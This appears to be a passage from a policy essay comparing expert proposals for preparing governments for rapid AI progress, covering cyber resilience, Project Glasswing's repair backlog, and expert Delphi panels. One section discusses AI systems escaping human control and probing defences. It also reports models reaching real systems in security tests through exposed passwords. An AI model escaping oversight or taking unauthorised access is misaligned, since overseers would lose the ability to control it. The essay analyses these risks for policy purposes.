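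Many of the proposed measures are simple. A company could limit how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, so that a fault does not produce thousands of them. Infrastructure operators could keep manual controls working. Data centres could develop ways to isolate one customer's AI system without disconnecting everyone else, which would have helped the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

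Companies may still invest too little in resilience, because a supplier's carelessness can harm even a careful firm. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, researchers saw the same problem in efforts to protect infrastructure. They suggested that businesses act together, and Jackson adds that regional or national governments could take the lead.

### The November finding on AI-assisted attacks

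Cybersecurity provides some of the first real evidence about whether ordinary precautions work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers combine automated hacking tools, built for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools search exhaustively and can find a forgotten password or key within minutes. But they exploit familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC concluded that good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

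This supports the case for adaptation, because a hospital can improve its passwords and updates without knowing which model an attacker will use. It doesn't show that most organisations are safe, because many have not followed this advice, even though it is old. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency also knows only about detected attacks. It says the current tools are easy to notice, so a quieter attack would be less likely to appear in its evidence.

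The finding may also soon be out of date. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that frontier models change "the risk calculus for all organisations". The warning came after two OpenAI models had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. These are still familiar precautions, but an organisation that updates its systems monthly would need more staff and better equipment to work at that speed.

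### Project Glasswing and the backlog of repairs

Defenders would have more time if they got powerful models before attackers did. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, rather than the public, so that they could look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by June.

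Software flaws stay dangerous until someone repairs them, and the repairs that outsiders can track have been slow. Anthropic reports some flaws to open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, and keeps a public record of the results. In November the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in that record, with 217 (0.6%) marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes. Some findings were also of little use, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

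That count leaves out much of the project. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without these ever appearing in the public record (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). VulnCheck's figures therefore cannot show that Glasswing has failed overall, but they are good evidence that open-source maintainers cannot keep up. Experts quoted in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) also describe repair as the main bottleneck. Paying maintainers and helping them test repairs would probably benefit open-source projects more than sending them more reports.

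The head start was also short. Within five months of Glasswing's launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cyberattacks. Safeguards make such a model harder to misuse, but defenders cannot assume they will keep an exclusive advantage for long.

### Why defenders may adapt more slowly

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Martin (2026) reports his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack has a clear test of success, because the malicious program either works or doesn't, and automated tools do well with such tests. Defence often lacks one. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step and take responsibility for it.

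His argument fits the wider evidence that AI improves fastest on tasks with checkable results. It may apply more to installing repairs on a working hospital network than to finding flaws, which also has a fairly clear test.

Chismon advises defenders to start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising reports of new threats, and to judge each automated action partly by how easily they could reverse it. The NCSC is developing its own AI defence system, Cyber Shield, but Chismon says organisations cannot wait for such systems and should keep improving their security in traditional ways. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models gradually, known as staged release, and giving defenders the best models first. Both measures depend on defenders having enough time to finish repairs before attackers get similar capabilities, so resilience works better alongside some control over how fast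 capabilities spread.

*The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that people find destructive uses of a technology sooner than constructive ones and that society can no longer consistently absorb the resulting shocks. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that institutions remain an important source of stability but need serious reform. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. The disagreement is largely about whether reform can happen quickly enough, and the Glasswing backlog is a discouraging sign.

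### Irreversible harms and escaped AI systems

Some AI harms can be repaired, as when a hospital restores its records from a backup, but deaths from an engineered virus cannot. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may cause permanent damage faster than societies can respond. For such harms, governments have to rely much more on avoidance and defence, such as restricting access to dangerous materials and detecting outbreaks early. They also have stronger reasons to restrict the AI capability itself. Supporters of adaptation can accept such restrictions, because Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to them.

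Resilience could also fail if AI systems escaped human control. Unlike a flood, a capable AI system could look for weaknesses in each new defence. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a gradual version of this danger, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work, requiring human approval, and removing harmful AI systems from positions of power. The last measure works only while people still have enough power to remove them. Jackson's scenarios leave out human extinction, so they cannot be used to address the concerns of people who fear it most.

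For less capable systems, ordinary defences may help more than this objection suggests. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means that good security might have prevented, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. But the models that beat the UK institute's hardest network did original security research, and passwords alone would not stop them. Infrastructure operators could still limit what such a system can reach by keeping manual controls and disconnecting equipment that does not need the internet, but only if they did so before it escaped.

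## How the expert proposals compare

Experts who want governments to prepare for rapid AI progress often recommend similar measures, such as outside testing. They disagree about whether to slow development, whether rules should be binding and who should control the most capable systems. Several large groups have issued joint statements, and researchers have surveyed experts about particular policies.

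### Joint statements by scientists

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, made one of the first detailed cases for preparing early. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The 25 authors thought AI that outperforms people in many critical fields might arrive within that decade or the next. Spending on training the leading models was tripling every year, chips were giving 1.4 times as much computing for the money, and training methods were becoming 2.5 times as efficient:

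3 × 1.4 × 2.5 ≈ 10.5-fold growth a year in effective training compute

MacAskill and Moorhouse later assumed a similar rate. The 2.5 figure is the least well supported, because it comes from research on computer vision rather than language models.

Bengio and colleagues wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, at a time when only 1–3% of AI papers dealt with safety. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Outside auditors would work on-site from the start of development, with full access to the model. Governments would prepare to license exceptionally capable systems and, if necessary, halt their development. Their central proposal was requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if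 progress slows. Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise against automatic triggers.

Governments have since adopted parts of this plan, including incident reporting. Zhang and colleagues note that California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that the EU's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the laws in California and New York let developers set their own capability thresholds, and the US federal government has not introduced licensing.

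In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Their subjects range from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, so the total is a poor measure of how well the states have prepared for rapid AI progress.

In September 2024, scientists and policy experts met in Venice for the third International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan and others signed its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The statement relies on experts' belief that AI will match and surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, and perhaps very soon, and cites no measured trend. The signers wanted states to agree on how to prepare for such AI systems "regardless of their development timescale".

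Under the IDAIS plan, each state would create an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities would write a global contingency plan together. An international body would ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including tripwires and model registration. Models below an "early-warning" threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of more capable ones would have to submit a quantitative safety case. States could require compliance for access to their markets. The signers also proposed global funds for verification research, since a state has little reason to keep an agreement if it cannot check whether others are keeping it.

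China moved quickly on the domestic half of this plan. Within three months, its national standards committee had drafted an emergency guide for generative AI, and 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had promised to assess models before release. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. The timing does not prove that the statement influenced any of this. In the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the Tsinghua professor Ya-Qin Zhang credits IDAIS statements with informing policy in many countries, including China, but that account dates from the Venice meeting, so he can only have meant earlier statements. The international half has gone much more slowly. The White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents, but this falls far short of a global contingency plan.

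### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a shared scientific assessment of AI that governments asked for after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations. Its main theme is an "evidence dilemma", essentially Collingridge's problem of acting too early or too late.

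According to the report, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The cost of training the leading models had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The report's best estimate is that training methods for language models become three times as efficient each year, but the studies are consistent with anything from two to six times. In the *Science* paper's calculation, that range would give total growth of 8-fold to 25-fold a year.

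The writers still treat all four of the OECD's scenarios for 2030, from a stall to rapid acceleration, as plausible. They come closest to giving advice when they call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential". They list many possible resilience measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups, but found little evidence of how well these work against AI-related harms.

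The evidence in the 2026 report ends before December 2025, so parts of it were out of date on publication. The report says models could complete tasks of up to 2.5 hours half the time, while METR's estimate for a new model in the month the report appeared was 12 hours. The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, which issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). A second assessment gives governments another interpretation of the evidence but does not commit them to act on it. In the months after the 2026 report, the United States relied on voluntary testing, while the EU gained the power to restrict models but postponed other parts of its AI Act.

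Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell took part in all three of these projects, so the projects are not three independent opinions. The 2026 report drew on a wider range of people. Its writers and senior advisers include two researchers from Forethought as well as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, and its reviewers include RAND, the Institute for Law & AI, Anthropic and OpenAI. These people and organisations saw much of the same evidence and still recommend very different policies, so most of their disagreement must have a cause other than ignorance of the published facts.

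### What a Delphi study can measure

A Delphi study surveys a panel of experts several times. The experts answer anonymously, see a summary of what the others thought and why, and can then change their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the extra rounds clear up misunderstandings about the questions. A variant called the Policy Delphi looks for the full range of opinion without pushing the panel towards consensus.

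More rounds cannot correct for who is missing from the panel. If the organisers invite mostly lawyers, or only enthusiasts reply, the panel can reach a firm consensus that a different group of equally qualified experts would reject.

### RAND's panel of American experts

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. In three rounds during January and February 2025, the experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures would be as ways to make developers reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

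The panel was not optimistic about most of the proposals, and by the end it was more sceptical that they were feasible. It thought the most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. It considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

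Romanosky and colleagues conclude that progress may depend on the states, industry and other groups outside the federal government. They suggest legal "safe harbours" to protect researchers who look for dangerous flaws. Another study, RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, examines what businesses and civil society could do where government falls short, such as using market pressure to reward safer developers.

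The forecast about Congress has held up so far. But the panel gave its answers more than a year before RAND published them, and by then California and New York had both passed binding laws. The experts also did not know about the Hugging Face break-in or that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, both of which would probably have made voluntary standards look less promising.

### The European Policy Delphi

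Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 European experts to take part in 2024, and 29 did, or about one in seven. The first round had 22 respondents and the second had 19, of whom 12 were returning. In the first round the experts rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, on scales from 1 to 5. The counts below follow from the published percentages and averages:

| Development | Rated it desirable (of 21) | Rated it likely (of 22) |
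|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 0 | 18 |
| Strong global treaties or institutions for AI exist by 2030 | 18 | 6 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger, more capable models | 10 | 3 |
| EU rules hinder innovation and drive companies away | 1 | 4 |

The paper reports a "high consensus" because 18 of the 22 respondents rated severe restrictions on larger models either "neutral" or "unlikely". Half of those 18 chose "neutral", so fewer than half of all respondents predicted that such restrictions were unlikely.

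In the second round, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. One respondent complained that AI companies had promised the UK early access for testing and then not provided it. When asked what would keep the AI Act up to date, 84% considered enforcement resources important, compared with 61% for a definition of AI that does not depend on particular techniques.

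Only one person from industry answered in that round. If ten more had joined and all had favoured self-regulation, the 80% would have fallen to a little over half. The second round asked mostly new questions instead of having people revise their earlier answers, so the study is closer to two linked surveys than to a conventional Delphi. It is good evidence of how European officials, academics and campaigners saw the problem in 2024, but weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

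### Why the panels disagreed

RAND's panel preferred voluntary standards to mandatory ones, while the European panel firmly rejected self-regulation. But the panels were answering different questions. The Americans had to consider what was feasible in the United States, and the Europeans were judging what the EU ought to do. An expert could want binding rules and still doubt that Congress would ever pass them.

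*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. On average, the panel gave 18 of 24 types of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including cyberattacks and weapons, and the concentration of power.

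In a summary of MIT's study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules. The panel held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, but it did not rate particular laws. The panel's probabilities are also hard to take literally. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure, and Saeri and colleagues present the numbers as a summary of belief, not as calibrated forecasts. The probabilities are more useful for ranking the risks than for deciding how strict a law should be.

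### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Trend relied on | Speed assumed | Who should act | First measure | What triggers more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues in *Science* | Growth in spending, chips and training methods | Perhaps superhuman in many fields this decade or next | Governments, and companies until laws are ready | Expert regulators with access to developers | Capability milestones, automatically |
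| IDAIS in Venice | Experts' expectations | Coming decades, perhaps very soon | States, acting together | National authorities for AI incidents | Early-warning thresholds |
| 2026 report | Task length, computing power, test scores | Anything from a stall to acceleration by 2030 | Leaves this to policymakers | None recommended | None recommended |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse (Forethought) | Growth in AI research effort | A century of progress in under a decade | Governments and developers | Trained officials with access to the best models | An agreed sign, such as AI doing half of machine learning research |
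| Sarma and colleagues (RAND) | Several indicators | Uncertain, but assume fast for security | Governments | Expertise, testing and international forums | Officials' judgment, prompted by indicators |
| Winter and Bullock | AI's growing military and economic importance | A real chance of transformative AI within ten years | National governments and the EU | Reporting duties and technical hiring | No date or capability named |
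| *AI 2040* | AI speeding up AI research | Smarter than people in one to ten years | The United States and China | A deal to avoid a race | If there is no deal, the US slows as much as it can alone |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Fast capability growth, slower institutional change | Fast for capabilities, slower for effects | Institutions across society | Reform and resilience | Not tied to a threshold |
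| Anthropic | AI's growing role in AI research | Powerful AI by early 2027, in a 2025 forecast | Congress and AI companies | Testing, audits and a wait before using new models for research | A much more capable model |
| OpenAI | How well models predict text | Too fast to keep scaling at full speed for long | AI companies | Shared limits on how far AI exceeds people | Limits loosen when safeguards are adequate |

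The proposals are vaguest about triggers. Both Bengio et al. and the Venice signers want thresholds but don't say where to set them, and OpenAI's condition would loosen a restriction rather than tighten one. Forethought and RAND are more specific. Both suggest acting or reconsidering when AI does about half of AI research, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that share. A government that adopted this trigger would need to require AI companies to provide the data.

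### Where most of them agree

The experts agree most widely on openness about risks. Bengio and colleagues, the Venice signers, and Winter and Bullock all want developers to report to governments, and RAND's sceptical panel ranked incentives for disclosure among its two best options. *AI 2040* goes much further and would have companies publish all their research. "Transparency" can therefore mean anything from filing a confidential incident report to giving every competitor the methods behind a model.

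Outside testing has nearly as much support. Bengio and colleagues, the Venice signers, Forethought, RAND's review, Winter and Bullock, and Anthropic all favour some form of it. There is less agreement on whether it should be compulsory. RAND's panel rated mandatory audits among the least promising measures, and OpenAI's published framework left the choice to the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 25% for outside checks on its safeguards because the checks appeared optional.

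Hiring technical staff into government is the least controversial measure. Winter and Bullock consider it the most important step, and Bengio and colleagues, RAND's review and Forethought all call for officials with more expertise. The Venice signers ask states to give their AI safety institutes enough resources. Kapoor and colleagues and the two companies put less emphasis on technical staff, though the tests and audits that Anthropic wants would need regulators who understand the results. Governments could start hiring before settling any of the larger disputes.

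### Slowing development

Kapoor and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they disagree about whether institutions will still set the pace of change once AI does its own research. Better test scores will not resolve this disagreement, because both sides expect them. It would be more informative to see whether AI research keeps accelerating as AI takes over more of it, and how quickly organisations hand important decisions to AI.

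Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want slower development but disagree about a full pause, mainly because of competition with China. Negotiations could help to answer the factual questions of whether China would sign an agreement and whether inspectors could verify it. But people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much risk of losing control to accept to keep a democratic country ahead, because that is a question of values.

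### Binding rules

The dispute over binding rules is partly about whether voluntary promises work. Events since the two policy panels met have mostly favoured the European view. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI's framework did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in. These are only two companies, and both still spend money on safety work that no law requires. But they are among the developers that have made the most detailed promises, so their failures are stronger evidence against voluntary promises than a careless company's would be.

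Evidence that promises fail does not show that legislators will write good rules. Winter and Bullock worry more about bad early rules, while Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Their disagreement is partly about values, because they weigh lost innovation and a small chance of disaster differently. The two positions are easier to reconcile on reporting and inspection rules than on licences, because a government can drop a reporting rule without having blocked any product.

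### Concentration of power

When asked to choose up to three main risks to democratic societies, 12 of the 22 experts on the European panel picked the concentration of power in AI companies, and only five picked the safety and security of advanced AI. As remedies, they rated publicly funded AI infrastructure 4.42 out of 5 on average, and growing Europe's own large AI companies 2.79. One respondent saw no reason why a large European company would treat citizens better than an American one.

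Forethought and the AI Futures Project share the fear but worry more that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country or the world. *AI 2040* would spread the technology among many companies, while MIRI's off switch would centralise control over computing power. Open-weight models also spread power but reduce control. The 2026 report found that the best of them were less than a year behind closed models.

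The dispute is partly about how well defenders can cope with widely available models. That is a factual question, and the backlog of software repairs under Project Glasswing is a reason for caution. The rest of the dispute is mostly about which danger people fear more. Someone who most fears an engineered pandemic will accept much more central control than someone who most fears a dictatorship.

### Who gains from each proposal

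Anthropic and OpenAI are proposing rules for their own industry. Anthropic's proposed testing requirements and waiting periods would also bind its competitors. Both companies could be sincere and still favour rules that they can afford to follow but a start-up cannot. Their proposals are more convincing where they would burden the company that made them and let outsiders check the result.

That also depends on who does the checking, and Anthropic chooses its own reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also recommends standard contracts, to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors.

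Academics also have interests that could affect their proposals. The *Science* paper's co-authors include Jeff Clune, who advised Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan, who joined it after the paper was written, and Gillian Hadfield, who had advised OpenAI until 2023. The paper recommends strict oversight, although such ties might make a researcher more lenient towards the companies. Several co-authors have a more direct interest because they work on AI safety, and the paper recommends that companies and governments devote a third of their AI research budgets to that field. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the 272-expert study and reviewed its design, though the researchers report that the bank had no influence on the results.

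Officials may also favor proposals that benefit their own institutions. Five people in each round of the European study came from the Commission or the European Parliament, and the panel rated more resources for the Commission's AI Office and national regulators as the most important measure for keeping the AI Act up to date. The panel may well be right, but a finance ministry would want an independent assessment.
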